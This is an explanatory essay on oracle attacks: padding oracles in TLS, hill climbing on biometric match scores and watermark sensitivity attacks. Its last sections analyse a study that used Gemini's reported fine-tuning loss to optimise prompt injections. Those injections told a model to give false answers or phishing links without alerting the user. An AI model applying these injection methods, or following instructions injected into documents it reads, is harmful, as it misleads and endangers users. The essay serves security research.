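### Repairs that failed on paper

Vaudenay went through several possible repairs himself. A designer might encrypt the message twice in CBC mode, hoping that the second pass would stop the attacker from steering the decrypted text. The attacker then sends three blocks, r, y and z, and the last one decrypts to

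C⁻¹(y ⊕ C⁻¹(z)) ⊕ C⁻¹(y) ⊕ r

Everything before the final r depends only on y and z, which the attacker keeps fixed, so the attacker can control the result by changing r, just as in ordinary CBC. A third pass doesn't help either. Moving the padding to the front of the message also fails if the sender transmits the initialisation vector, because the attacker can alter that instead.

Another idea was to append a hash, a short fingerprint of the padded message, before encrypting. An altered message would almost never match its hash. But computing a hash takes no key, and David Wagner found a way to exploit this. His attack works when the attacker can get the sender to add text after a secret. The attacker guesses the secret, works out the padding and hash that would complete the guessed message, and has the sender add them. After the sender encrypts everything, the attacker cuts off whatever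 follows the inserted hash and forwards the rest. The receiver accepts it only if the guess was right.

Vaudenay had thought adding authentication would be overkill, but Wagner's attack changed his mind. He proposed that the sender pad the message first and then authenticate and encrypt it, so that the receiver could check authenticity before looking at the padding. He had no proof that this was secure, and he titled the proposal "A Fix which May Work".

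Black and Urtubia tested whether a better padding rule would stop the attacks. Of eight rules, four let an attacker with a padding oracle decrypt messages efficiently, two let the attacker confirm guesses, and two revealed nothing. In one of the last two, the sender fills the block with copies of any byte that differs from the last byte of the message, and the receiver strips all the identical bytes at the end. Every possible block then counts as correctly padded, so the server never reports a padding error.

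Even these two rules failed against a different leak. Black and Urtubia imagined a relay that decrypts padded messages and re-encrypts them in a mode that does not hide their length. An attacker who sees the length of the output learns where the padding began. The bitwise rule pads with a 1 and then 0s, so this position is that of the last 1 in the block. The attacker flips that bit to 0, sends the message again and learns the position of the 1 before it. Reading a random AES block this way takes about 64 queries, even though the bitwise rule makes decryption with a padding oracle infeasible.

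They concluded that designers would probably never find and close every such leak. They recommended removing malleability instead, since all the attacks relied on it.

### Servers that end the session

Vaudenay uses the term *bomb oracle* for an oracle that stops working after a wrong guess. A TLS 1.0 server was a bomb oracle because it ended the session at the first padding error, and the next session used a new key. TLS also encrypted its error messages, so an eavesdropper could not read them. After Vaudenay's attack became known, the developers of OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, made it send the same error for bad padding and for a bad authentication code as a further precaution.

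In 2003, Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues got past all of these obstacles in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*. They inferred the type of error from the response time, because the server checked the authentication code only if the padding was correct, and the check took time. To make the check take longer, they put random blocks in front of the message until it reached the maximum length, about 18,000 bytes. On their local network, the server took an average of 23.63 milliseconds to respond if the padding was correct and 21.57 if it was not. The standard deviation of individual times was up to 1.86 milliseconds.

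To cope with the broken sessions, they attacked a secret that the client sends every time it connects, such as an email password. Let x be the plaintext block that contains the password, y its ciphertext and y′ the ciphertext block before it. Both y and y′ change with each session, but x stays the same. If the attacker picks a block d and puts r = y′ ⊕ d in front of y, the server's result is

C⁻¹(y) ⊕ y′ ⊕ d = x ⊕ d

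which no longer depends on the key. The attacker can therefore test the same guess about x in as many sessions as necessary.

Microsoft's Outlook Express gave attackers plenty of sessions. By default it checked for mail every five minutes and logged in separately for each folder, so a user with five folders produced 60 sessions an hour, and it kept reconnecting despite the errors. For an eight-character password from a dictionary of 712,786 words, Canvel and colleagues calculated that 166 sessions would give an even chance of success and 380 sessions a 99 per cent chance. With five folders checked every minute, 166 sessions would take about half an hour. A random block would need 4,239 sessions for an even chance.

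If every answer had been correct, the dictionary attack would have needed only 31 guesses on average, compared with a theoretical minimum of 20 yes-or-no questions for a dictionary of that size. The attack used the other sessions to repeat measurements. The attacker also had to sit between the client and the server, and the researchers had to configure the server to require CBC, because Outlook used a different cipher by default.

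### How repetition removes noise

A single response time is poor evidence of whether the padding is valid. If the attacker sets the cutoff halfway between the two averages, at 22.60 milliseconds, and the times follow a bell curve, the attacker will misjudge the padding about 29 per cent of the time.

Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. If single measurements have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent measurements has a standard deviation of

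σ/√n

With 16 measurements, the spread falls from 1.86 to about 0.47 milliseconds, while the gap between the two cases stays at 2.06 milliseconds. The attacker is then wrong only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

The number of measurements needed for a given reliability grows with (σ/gap)², so a gap a tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many. Canvel and colleagues reduced the number by stopping as soon as the evidence for or against a guess was strong enough. By their formulas, the 166-session attack takes four or five measurements on average to reject a wrong guess and about eight to accept a right one. Stopping early took between a fifth and a quarter of the sessions that a fixed number of measurements per guess would have taken.

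By the same arithmetic, random delays are a weak defence. Suppose the server adds a random delay of up to ten milliseconds to each response, nearly five times the gap that the delay is meant to hide. This raises the standard deviation from 1.86 to about 3.4 milliseconds, so the attacker needs only about 3.4 times as many measurements, while every honest user waits an extra five milliseconds on average. Canvel and colleagues had suggested random delays as an extra precaution, but later researchers dismissed such delays as ineffective.

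Averaging removes only noise that changes from one measurement to the next. If the server always added the same delay to the same query, averaging repeated queries would not remove that delay. An attacker also gains little from averaging if the server permits only a few attempts.

OpenSSL's developers tried to remove the time difference. According to their change note, quoted in a post to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2003), the library would compute the authentication code even after finding incorrect padding. The Register (2003) reported that versions 0.9.6i and 0.9.7a did not have the problem. Canvel and colleagues argued that the protocol was at fault because it gave programmers so many ways to make mistakes. They recommended that future versions of TLS compute the authentication code after the padding.

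### Lucky Thirteen

TLS 1.1 and 1.2 kept the old order but told programmers to compute the authentication code even when the padding was wrong. In that case the server cannot tell where the message ends, so the standards advised it to assume that there was no padding. This left a small timing difference, which the standards described as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

Ten years after the password attack, AlFardan and Paterson, in *Lucky Thirteen*, exploited it. The server computes the code with a hash function that works through its input in 64-byte pieces. Up to 55 bytes of input take four steps and 56 to 119 bytes take five. The input consists of the message and 13 bytes of header information, which gave the attack its name. The attacker sends a ciphertext that decrypts to 64 bytes, of which the server takes 20 to be the authentication code:

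| End of the decrypted text | Bytes removed as padding | Bytes hashed, including the header | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect padding | 0 | 57 | 5 |
| One byte of correct padding | 1 | 56 | 5 |
| Two or more bytes of correct padding | 2 or more | 55 or fewer | 4 |

A slightly faster error message therefore reveals at least two bytes of correct padding. The step the server skips takes 500 to 1,000 processor cycles, less than a microsecond.

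The attacker has to guess two bytes at once, which can take up to 256² = 65,536 guesses. To overcome the noise, AlFardan and Paterson allowed 128 measurements per guess, or about 8.4 million sessions for a block. They estimated that this would take 64 hours on their network and did not run the full attack on TLS. They recovered single bytes whose neighbour they already knew, succeeding 93 per cent of the time with about 33,000 sessions and 100 per cent with about 66,000. They estimated that the attack would need 8,192 sessions per byte of a login cookie if a malicious script in the victim's browser opened the sessions and positioned the cookie conveniently.

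"Lucky Thirteen" predicts that its timing attack on TLS will fail if the attacker is more than a few network hops from the server. DTLS, a relative of TLS for applications such as voice calls, was more vulnerable because its sessions survive errors and an attacker can send a burst of identical packets so that the tiny delays add up.

Two years earlier, Paterson and two other colleagues had proved that this part of TLS was secure, assuming an attacker could not discover why decryption had failed. AlFardan and Paterson found that real implementations did not meet that assumption, and that none of those they examined got the processing completely right.

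Several developers released patches to remove the timing difference, but AlFardan and Paterson recommended replacing CBC in TLS with authenticated encryption in the long run. Few sites could make that change at the time, because TLS had supported authenticated encryption only since version 1.2. A survey of 200,000 websites in January 2013 found that 11.4 per cent supported that version.

### POODLE

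Even an up-to-date server could be vulnerable if it still accepted SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996. Many browsers retried a failed connection with older and older protocol versions, and an attacker on the network could make connections fail until the browser reached SSL 3.0. Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014), the blog post that announced the attack, noted that nearly all browsers still supported SSL 3.0.

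*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) describes an attack that exploits how SSL 3.0 handles padding. The authentication code does not cover the padding, and only the last padding byte has a prescribed value. If the padding fills a whole sixteen-byte block, that byte must be 15. The attacker replaces the padding block with a copy of an earlier ciphertext block that encrypts part of a login cookie. The message and its code remain intact, so the server accepts the altered ciphertext if the copied block happens to decrypt to something that ends in 15. If it does, the attacker can calculate the last byte of that part of the cookie.

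The attack needs no timing, because the server openly accepts or rejects the message. It takes 256 requests per byte on average, twice as many as the attack on a server that keeps its session open. Each request is freshly encrypted, so the attacker cannot rule out values one by one and has the same 1 in 256 chance of success every time.

A script on a malicious web page makes the victim's browser send the requests to the target site repeatedly, and the browser automatically attaches the cookie to each one. After each success, the attacker has the script change the lengths of the web address and the request body to move the next unknown byte to the end of a block.

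Möller and colleagues saw no reasonable workaround within SSL 3.0 and advised disabling it. For sites that still needed it, they recommended that browsers include a signal in every retry. An updated server that receives the signal refuses the connection if it supports a newer version than the browser offered.

### Scanning the web

Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA had a similar history. In older versions of TLS, the browser could choose a secret and send it encrypted with the server's RSA key. Both sides then derived their session keys from that secret. Under the standard from 1999 onward, a server that found bad padding was supposed to continue with a random secret. The connection would then fail a few messages later, just as it would for an attacker who had produced correct padding without knowing the secret.

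The rule was unclear about what a server should do if the padding was right but the version number inside was wrong. In 2003 three Czech researchers, Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa, used that version check as another oracle. A server that generated the random secret only after finding an error could also reveal the error through the extra time this took. Each new version of TLS added instructions, until TLS 1.2 offered two alternative procedures with their own variations.

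In *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (2018), Böck, Somorovsky and Young tested whether servers followed these instructions. They sent each server five messages, one correct and four with different faults, and compared the responses. If all five responses matched, they tried again without the messages that normally come next. Some servers returned different error codes, while others sent the same error twice, cut the connection or simply waited.

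The researchers found 27,965 vulnerable hosts, or 2.8 per cent of the million most popular websites. Of the top 100, 27 were vulnerable, largely because big sites often used equipment from one vendor, F5. The attack took tens of thousands of connections and let the attacker sign messages as well as decrypt them. As proof, they signed a message with the private key for facebook.com.

Facebook traced that fault to its own modification of OpenSSL and patched it within a week. Böck and colleagues then held back the later messages of the exchange and found that the server waited for those messages if the padding was correct, but closed the connection after certain padding errors. Facebook needed a second patch. Cisco would not repair one affected product, because it had ended support for that product in 2013. The product could exchange keys only through RSA, so its owners had no safe way to configure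 it.

*Scalable Scanning and Automatic Classification of TLS Padding Oracle Vulnerabilities* (Merget, Somorovsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparable scan for CBC padding oracles. OpenSSL's developers had already introduced a bug while trying to fix Lucky Thirteen, which made the library return different error messages. The researchers suspected that other programmers had made similar mistakes. They tried 25 malformed messages on 50,000 servers under various settings, then used the most revealing combinations to scan the million most popular sites.

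About 1.83 per cent of the servers were vulnerable, and their responses fell into 93 distinct patterns. This is probably an underestimate, because Merget and colleagues counted a server only if it responded identically in three separate scans. Earlier attacks on CBC in TLS had mostly depended on precise timing, since the error messages are encrypted. But many of these servers sent a different number of messages, or closed the connection differently, depending on the padding. An eavesdropper can see both without decrypting anything. The researchers reported the faults to the affected companies, including Amazon, Cisco and Oracle.

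Böck and colleagues had not looked for small timing differences, and they warned that servers that passed their test might still be vulnerable. Some libraries, for example, process a decrypted number slightly faster if it begins with zeros. Hubert Kario of Red Hat confirmed the danger in 2023. In *Everlasting ROBOT: The Marvin Attack*, he attacked several RSA implementations using only the time they took to decrypt. He recommended no longer encrypting with the old padding standard.

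### Repairs that lasted

With authenticated encryption, an attacker without the key has practically no chance of getting an altered message accepted. The server can safely report the rejection because the attacker already expects it and so learns nothing from it, even by repeating the query.

The repair took little extra computation from the start. In 2002, Black and Urtubia estimated that the fastest authentication codes took about ten processor cycles per byte. OCB, a mode that encrypts and authenticates together, was only about 6.5 per cent slower than CBC alone. But Black and Urtubia warned that the oracle returns if the receiver removes the padding before verifying the code. Manger had exploited a similar mistake in RSA.

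TLS 1.3, published in 2018, required authenticated encryption. It dropped CBC and RSA key exchange, so programmers no longer had to hide padding errors in either.

But a new protocol version does not protect a server that still accepts old ones. An attacker may force a connection back to an older version, as in POODLE, or exploit a key that two servers share. Böck and colleagues found that WhatsApp's main website was safe, but several of its subdomains were vulnerable and used a certificate that was also valid for the main site. A fast enough attacker could have used the subdomains to impersonate the main site. Researchers had already shown in 2015 that an oracle in an old protocol could endanger TLS 1.3 in a similar way.

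Böck and colleagues therefore urged operators to switch off RSA key exchange in the older versions too. This would affect few connections to websites, since Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many sites, told them that only about one per cent of its connections still used it. Switching it off was harder for email, because some users of a mail server that one of the researchers ran still depended on it. Those he asked were all using the mail app that came with old Android phones.

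## What changes when a system leaks a score instead of yes or no?

A padding oracle returns only yes or no, whereas a training loss is a number. Security researchers studied leaked numbers long before fine-tuning services existed, mostly in systems that recognise people by their faces or fingerprints. Such a system stores a *template*, a compact list of features computed from a photograph. When somebody asks for access, the system compares a new photograph with the template and calculates a *match score*. A high score means the two probably belong to the same person.

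An attacker who can see the scores can use *hill climbing*. The attacker submits a picture, changes it slightly and submits it again, keeping the change only if the score rises. After many rounds the picture scores much higher than it did at the start, but the attacker may get stuck on a picture that no small change improves, even though a very different picture would score higher.

### Regenerating a face

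Andy Adler, an engineer at the University of Ottawa, describes recreating faces without reading their templates in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates* (2003). His program had only the target's identity number in a database and could request the match score for any picture. In the early 2000s, vendors of biometric systems maintained that nobody could recreate a person's picture even from a template. Templates were only a few hundred bytes long, and their format was secret.

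The program scored a collection of unrelated faces and started from the best match. It altered this face with *eigenfaces*, patterns of light and dark that statistical analysis extracts from many photographs and that combine to form a face. At each step, the program tried six amounts of one eigenface and kept the version with the best score.

The score rose from 0.72, which indicated very dissimilar people, to 0.94, which indicated a very probable match. Most of the improvement came early, and the score levelled off after about 2,500 steps, or 15,000 comparisons. The program mainly changed the eyebrows, nose and mouth. It hardly changed the hair, the ears or the width of the face, probably because the template did not record them. Encrypting the stored templates would not have stopped the attack, because the system still had to calculate scores. Adler contrasts this with a well-designed password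 check, which accepts or rejects a guess without revealing how close it was.

### Rounded scores

As a defence, the BioAPI consortium, which wrote a standard for biometric software, proposed that systems report scores only in fixed steps, so that a small change to the picture would usually leave the reported score unchanged. According to the standard, as Adler quotes it in his slides *Can images be regenerated from biometric templates?* (2003), this "eliminates this method of attack".

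A rounded score still changes when the underlying score crosses from one step to the next. In *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (2004), Adler divided the picture into quadrants and worked on one at a time. Before trying any changes, his program added just enough noise to the diagonally opposite quadrant to lower the reported score by one step. The underlying score was then slightly below a boundary, so a small improvement could push it back over. The program kept the best change, removed the noise and moved to the next quadrant. Manger's attack on RSA does something similar by using multipliers that place the boundary in the middle of the remaining candidates.

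Adler tested this on a commercial face-recognition program with five randomly chosen targets and three sizes of step. Each run took 3,000 rounds, 135,000 comparisons and about two hours on a desktop computer. He measured progress as "confidence", the probability that two pictures with a given score show the same person. For a representative target it started at 0.229 and ended as follows:

| Size of the rounding step | Final confidence |
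|---|---|
| 0.001 (practically no rounding) | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 |
| 1.0 | 0.978 |

Even with the coarsest rounding, every regenerated picture reached a confidence above 0.95. Rounding did slow the attack and lower its best result. With steps of 1.0, the picture would not have fooled a system set to admit one impostor in a hundred. But steps that large also make the score much less useful, since a single step could correspond to a change of 10.6 per cent in confidence. Adler stopped after 3,000 rounds and used only the 100 most important eigenfaces, and he expected a longer search with more eigenfaces to do better.

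### How much of the number an attack uses

A score with seven decimal digits can take ten million values, so it could carry up to log₂ 10⁷, or about 23 bits, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Hill climbing uses very little of this information. Adler's first program made six comparisons and kept one of six pictures, a choice that conveys at most log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits, or 0.43 bits per comparison. The size of the winner's lead doesn't affect the choice, so extra digits help only when two candidates would otherwise tie.

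*Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System* (Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues, 2009) describes an attack that also used little of the information in the scores. The program generated 25 artificial faces at a time from a statistical model, kept the five with the highest scores and shifted the model towards them. There are 53,130 ways to choose five faces from 25, so each round used at most 15.7 bits of information, or 0.63 bits per score.

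To use the rest of the number, an attacker has to know how the system calculates it. Suppose a system hides a point on a map and reports the squared distance from any point the attacker names. The attacker names (0, 0) and gets 25, then (1, 0) and gets 20, then (0, 1) and gets 18. If the hidden point is (x, y), the first two answers mean that

x² + y² = 25  and  (x − 1)² + y² = 20

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the squares and leaves 2x − 1 = 5, so x is 3. The first and third equations give y = 4 in the same way. Three exact distances are enough to locate the point without a search.

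Many face-recognition systems compare templates by this kind of distance, but a template may have 512 coordinates instead of two. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026), the attacker can submit made-up templates directly. With 513 scores, solving the equations recovered the stored template almost perfectly. Hill climbing on the same scores still had an average error of about 0.33 after 4,000 attempts. An attacker who solves equations depends heavily on precise scores. On a second system, where encryption made the scores noisier, the same approach left an error of 0.06 to 0.07.

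Rahimi and colleagues then removed the scores, so the system returned only whether it accepted a template. It accepts every template within a certain distance of the stored one, so the accepted templates fill a sphere centred on the stored template. The attacker first finds any accepted template by trial and error, then moves away from it in a random direction and locates the surface by binary search. All points on the surface are equally far from the centre, so the attacker can use 513 of them to find the centre with the same equations. Each point takes 20 queries, for a total of 10,260, plus an average of 100 or 1,000 to find the first accepted template, depending on how strict the system is. The error was below 0.0001.

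In this case, one exact score replaces about twenty yes-or-no answers. Hill climbing, by contrast, extracts less than one bit from each score, no more than a yes-or-no answer could carry. It still has an advantage over an attack that uses yes-or-no answers, because a score can rank two candidates that are both far from good enough. An attacker who gets only yes-or-no answers learns almost nothing until the first "yes". In the attack on the sphere, that takes at most about a thousand tries, but if only one candidate in a billion were acceptable, the attacker would probably never get a "yes".

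### When a better score doesn't help

A precise score is useful to an attacker only if it correlates with what the attacker wants. A match score calculated against the wrong person's template could be correct to seven digits and still lead the attacker to the wrong face. Two attackers may also want different things from the same system, so a score that helps one may not help the other.

Galbally and colleagues attacked 200 accounts and got into 172 of them. At the strictest setting, this took about 4,300 to 4,500 comparisons on average, against an expected 10,000 for trying faces at random. At a laxer setting, where random faces would succeed after about 1,000 tries, hill climbing needed 840, so the scores saved little when the goal was easy to hit by luck. (Trying real faces at random also requires a large collection of them, which hill climbing does not.)

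The attack failed on the other 28 accounts under every combination of settings that gave the best success rate. In the two examples that Galbally and colleagues show, the score climbed quickly and then stayed flat below the threshold for hundreds of rounds. The owners of these accounts had registered with very dissimilar photographs, which varied in pose, blur or whether the owner wore glasses. The system averaged the scores against four such photographs, and it rejected even other genuine pictures of the owners.

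The artificial faces nevertheless looked very much like the owners, so an attacker would have learned what these people looked like without gaining access. The hill climbing that Rahimi and colleagues tested had the opposite result. It reconstructed the template poorly, with an error of 0.33, but the reconstruction would have been good enough for access because the system accepted anything closer than a threshold of between 0.97 and 1.44.

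Even when a score measures exactly the right thing, an attacker may not be able to reach the target by raising the score step by step. Suppose two changes to a picture would raise the score if made together, but each lowers it when made alone. A hill-climbing attacker who tests one change at a time rejects both and gets stuck at a *local optimum*. More digits in the score do not help, since they only measure the drop more exactly. The attacker can start again from a different picture or make larger changes. Adler found that the kind of change mattered most. Eigenfaces, which alter the whole face smoothly, worked well, but patterns with abrupt edges did not.

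### Watermarks and classifiers

A digital watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher adds to a picture or recording to trace copies. People do not notice it, but a detector that has the pattern can find it. Some detectors are built into players that anyone can buy, so a pirate can test altered copies as often as necessary. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, treated such a detector as an oracle that reveals up to one bit per experiment, and proposed a way to reduce the leak by orders of magnitude.

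A watermark detector usually reports only whether the watermark is present. In a sensitivity attack, the pirate first distorts a marked picture until the detector only just recognises the watermark, for example by turning pixels grey one after another. At that point even a small change can reverse the detector's answer. The pirate then makes small changes and notes which ones reverse it, which reveals how much each part of the picture contributes to detection. If the detector simply adds up these contributions, the number of borderline pictures needed to recover the watermark grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. Adler's use of noise against rounded scores also depends on working at a boundary.

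Around 2017, researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig noticed that people who attacked machine-learning classifiers had been reinventing these methods. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, and an *evasion attack* alters an input just enough to change its category. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, wrote both attacks as the same problem. Given an input x and a system f, the attacker looks for the smallest change t such that

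f(x + t) = the answer the attacker wants

An attacker wants a watermark detector to return "not present" or a spam filter to return "legitimate". In both cases, the attacker treats the input as a point in a high-dimensional space and tries to move it across a boundary.

Quiring and colleagues tested the parallel between watermarking and machine learning by applying methods from each field to the other. They trained a neural network on 40,000 pictures to imitate a watermark detector, then used the network's numerical output to guide changes that removed the watermarks from all 250 marked pictures they attacked. The search easily got stuck in local optima, so they had to vary its starting position and take other precautions. They also took a watermarking defence that watches for series of queries close to a boundary and used it to hinder the copying of decision trees, a simple kind of classifier.

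These experiments are from an earlier period of machine learning, but the formal argument does not depend on the models used. However, it shows only that the attacks have the same form. Their difficulty depends on the shape of the boundary. The paper's preprint, *Fraternal Twins* (2017), notes that a leading watermark attack is guaranteed to find the smallest change only if the boundary is convex, meaning it has no dents. A watermark's designer can choose its boundary fairly freely, but a classifier's boundary has to fit its training data.

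### The closest precedent

Of these cases, hill climbing on match scores most resembles a search guided by training loss. In both, the system calculates a number by comparing the attacker's input with a fixed target, and the attacker uses that number to choose between candidates without knowing how it was calculated. Solving equations for a face template requires a known formula for distance, and nobody has such a formula for how a prompt affects the loss. A watermark detector resembles a loss leak less because it usually answers yes or no, and the attacker first has to find the boundary between the two answers.

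The aim of an attack on a language model is closer to that of evasion, though, because any prompt that works will do, whereas Adler's attack targeted one particular face. Quiring and colleagues distinguish evasion attacks by whether the classifier returns a label or a score. An attacker who sees scores can use them to move towards the decision boundary even when far from it.

The resemblance is weakest in how the input can change. An attacker can add a tiny amount of an eigenface to a picture and expect a tiny change in the score, but can't count on this with prompts, which change by whole tokens. The success of hill climbing on faces therefore doesn't guarantee that a loss will lead steadily to a working prompt. It also doesn't guarantee that the reported loss tracks the model's behaviour closely enough to be useful, so Labunets and colleagues had to measure this on Gemini.

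## What did the study of Google's fine-tuning loss find?

When a training run barely changes a model, the loss it reports is effectively the original model's loss. An attacker can use that loss to rank candidate texts by how likely the model is to give a chosen reply to each one.

Labunets and colleagues tested this on two of Google's Gemini models, 1.5 Flash and 1.0 Pro. They took forty hand-written prompt injections and searched for extra text that would make them succeed more often. The success rate rose from 27.5 to 65.3 per cent on 1.5 Flash, and from 42.5 to 82.0 per cent on 1.0 Pro. But a search that used random numbers in place of the loss achieved a little under half of this improvement.

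### What the reported number measures

Google did not document how it calculated the reported loss, so the figure might cover only the target text, cover the prompt as well, or measure something else. To find out, the researchers needed the model's actual log-probabilities, which the Gemini API, the service they were testing, did not return. Vertex AI, a separate Google platform for businesses, did report an average log-probability per token for replies the model had written. The researchers assumed that both services ran the same model and used these averages as their standard.

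They started with three prompts. For each one, they cut the model's reply off at different lengths and compared the loss with the reply's total negative log-probability. Both numbers grew as the reply got longer, and the difference between them stayed nearly constant. The size of the difference varied from prompt to prompt. Labunets and colleagues therefore conjectured that

loss = K(X) + total negative log-probability of the target

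where K(X) depends on the prompt X but not on the target. They could not establish how the service calculated K(X). It may have included the improbability of the prompt's own tokens.

To test the formula, the researchers collected the model's answers to ten open-ended questions and cut them all to the same length. They fitted a straight line to the ten pairs of losses and log-probabilities and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for (1 for a perfect fit). If the formula is right, R² should approach 1 as the answers get longer, because K(X) stays the same while the differences between the totals grow.

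Some made-up figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that K(X) has a standard deviation of 10 across the questions, that the negative log-probability per token has a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the two are unrelated:

| Length of the answers in tokens | Standard deviation of the totals | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.998 |

In the actual experiment, R² also rose with answer length and approached 1 for long answers. This is good evidence that the reported loss contains the log-probability of the target, though the sample was only ten questions and K(X) remains unexplained.

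### Comparing similar prompts

Labunets and colleagues conclude that the loss is an almost perfect proxy signal when the target is long. The regression doesn't quite establish this for an attack, because it compares different questions with different answers, whereas an attacker compares slightly different prompts for the same target. Each change to the prompt can also change K(X).

Suppose one candidate prompt has a K(X) of 40.0 and gives the target a negative log-probability of 6.0, so the service reports a loss of 46.0. A second candidate has a K(X) of 38.5 and a negative log-probability of 7.0, so its reported loss is 45.5. The second has the lower loss, but the first makes the target 2.7 times as likely. Sending the two prompts again would not correct the ranking, because each prompt's K(X) is the same every time.

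The researchers therefore ran a ranking test with short targets, where K(X) should cause the most trouble. They chose three trivia questions with short, fixed answers, such as the name of the first president of the United States. For each question they made ten variants by adding a random token, and kept only variants that still produced the same answer. They picked the variant with the lowest loss and checked its rank among all ten by true log-probability. They did this 100 times per question, with new variants each time.

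The variant chosen using the loss usually ranked among the top few of ten for all three questions, though it was often not the best. If the loss were useless, the chosen variant would be equally likely to have any rank. A search can make progress with such a signal as long as the candidates it picks are better than average.

The ranking test had to use answers that the model already gave, because Vertex AI reported log-probabilities only for the model's own replies. In an attack, the target is usually a reply that the model would not otherwise give, and the test does not show how well the loss ranks prompts when the target is still very improbable.

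The service returned the losses in a shuffled order, which added another source of error. The researchers' method of matching losses to candidates put about 7 to 8 per cent in the wrong position, which they considered tolerable because the ranking was already noisy.

Even an exact loss is only a proxy for a successful attack. The researchers ran a simulation on Gemma 2, a Google model whose public weights let them calculate the loss themselves. Giving the search more candidates to choose from raised the success rate at first. Beyond a certain point, adding candidates still lowered the loss but did not significantly improve the success rate. It seems that making the target more probable eventually stopped changing what the model wrote.

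### Forty injections

The main test used examples from PurpleLlama, a collection of security tests from Meta. Each example has general instructions for the model, a user's question, and a document that contains an injected instruction. For instance, the user may ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to report a false conclusion or send the user to a phishing site. Some injections are direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, while others use persuasion, a change of language or a hypothetical scenario.

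The researchers drew forty examples at random from about 55. They excluded those that disguised the instruction in an unusual encoding, because Gemini didn't follow such instructions. Leaving them out raises all the success rates somewhat, including that of the unmodified injections.

The researchers kept each hand-written instruction unchanged and searched for text to put around it. They found the instruction ambiguous in 15 of the 40 examples, and started the search for those from a short clarifying phrase. They used fine-tuning only to obtain losses, and tested the resulting texts on the ordinary model.

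OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each reply counted as a success. PurpleLlama supplies a question for the judge with every example, but the researchers found these questions too permissive. In one example, the injected instruction was to give 100 as the sum of several populations. In one reply, the model called the question a bit of a trick and explained the instruction to the user, which passed because the reply mentioned 100. In another, the model stated without comment that the sum was "one hundred", which failed because the number was in words instead of digits.

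Labunets and colleagues rewrote the questions so that a reply counted only if it carried out the injected instruction without alerting the user. This makes sense for their attacker, who wants the victim to notice nothing, but it means their percentages are not directly comparable with other results on PurpleLlama.

The judge saw only the model's written replies, so the test covered false summaries, wrong answers and links to phishing sites, but not the theft of private email that the researchers describe when introducing the threat. Making an assistant that can send messages act against its user takes more than one sentence of misleading text, and the study did not measure how often the attack would succeed in that case.

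### What the loss contributed

To find out how much the loss mattered, the researchers ran an *ablation*, which is a repeat of an experiment with one component removed. They gave the search random numbers instead of losses and left everything else the same. The results on the two models were very similar:

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified injections | 27.5% | 42.5% |
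| Search with random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search with the loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |
| Total gain | 37.8 points | 39.5 points |
| Gain due to the loss | 21.5 points | 20.7 points |

The leaked loss accounts for 57 per cent of the gain in success rate on 1.5 Flash and 52 per cent on 1.0 Pro. The rest of the procedure accounts for the remaining 16.3 and 18.8 percentage points, respectively. On 1.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 27.5 to 65.3 per cent, and attributing that whole rise to the loss would make its contribution look nearly twice as large as it was.

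Labunets and colleagues were surprised by how well the random version did, and suggest that replacing tokens at random may itself be an effective attack on Gemini. Some of the gain may instead come from clearer wording, because the random version also included the clarifying phrases they had added to 15 examples, while the unmodified injections did not.

The random version also had many tries. After every round of the search, the researchers sampled the model's replies to the current text and had GPT-4o judge them. For each example, they reported the score of the best round. An unmodified injection is a single text, so there are no rounds to choose from. Even if random additions rarely help, at least one may well help in dozens of rounds, and the researchers would then keep it. So even the random version used some feedback from the model's visible replies.

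Reporting the best round can also inflate a score through luck. Suppose forty texts each have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and a researcher scores each on 20 replies. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the highest will average about 74 per cent.

Luck of this kind affects both versions of the search, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them. A further test supports this. The researchers tried the texts found on 1.0 Pro on another version of the same model, with the *temperature* set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most probable one. The search with the loss reached 88.0 per cent, and the random version 62.5 per cent. The gap was, if anything, slightly wider with most of the chance in the replies removed.

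The sample is still small, and a difference of 21 points corresponds to about eight or nine of the forty injections. The standard deviations in the main results, between 2.2 and 4.2 points, measure how much the scores varied when the researchers sampled and judged the replies again. They do not include the variation from using a different set of forty examples, which could be around 7.5 points in either direction for a success rate of 65 per cent. The results for the two models were nearly the same, which is reassuring, but both models were tested on the same forty examples.

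On balance, the ablation is convincing evidence that the loss helped, but not that an attacker needs it. To show need, the researchers would have had to compare their search with one that made the best possible use of the model's visible replies, rather than using them only to choose the best round at the end.

### Time and money

Attacking one example took 90 fine-tuning requests. Each request took about ten minutes on the older 1.0 Pro and up to forty minutes on the newer 1.5 Flash, so one attack took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and up to 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. Forty attacks run one after another would take about 25 days on 1.0 Pro and up to 100 days on 1.5 Flash. The researchers could run several at once, but parallel requests from the same account slowed each other down.

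Labunets and colleagues consider the number of requests a more reliable measure than waiting time, which depended on Google's servers. But each request returned losses for a large set of candidates, so an attack on one example used tens of thousands of loss values. The number of loss values is therefore the better measure for comparing the attack with a padding oracle, which returns one bit per query.

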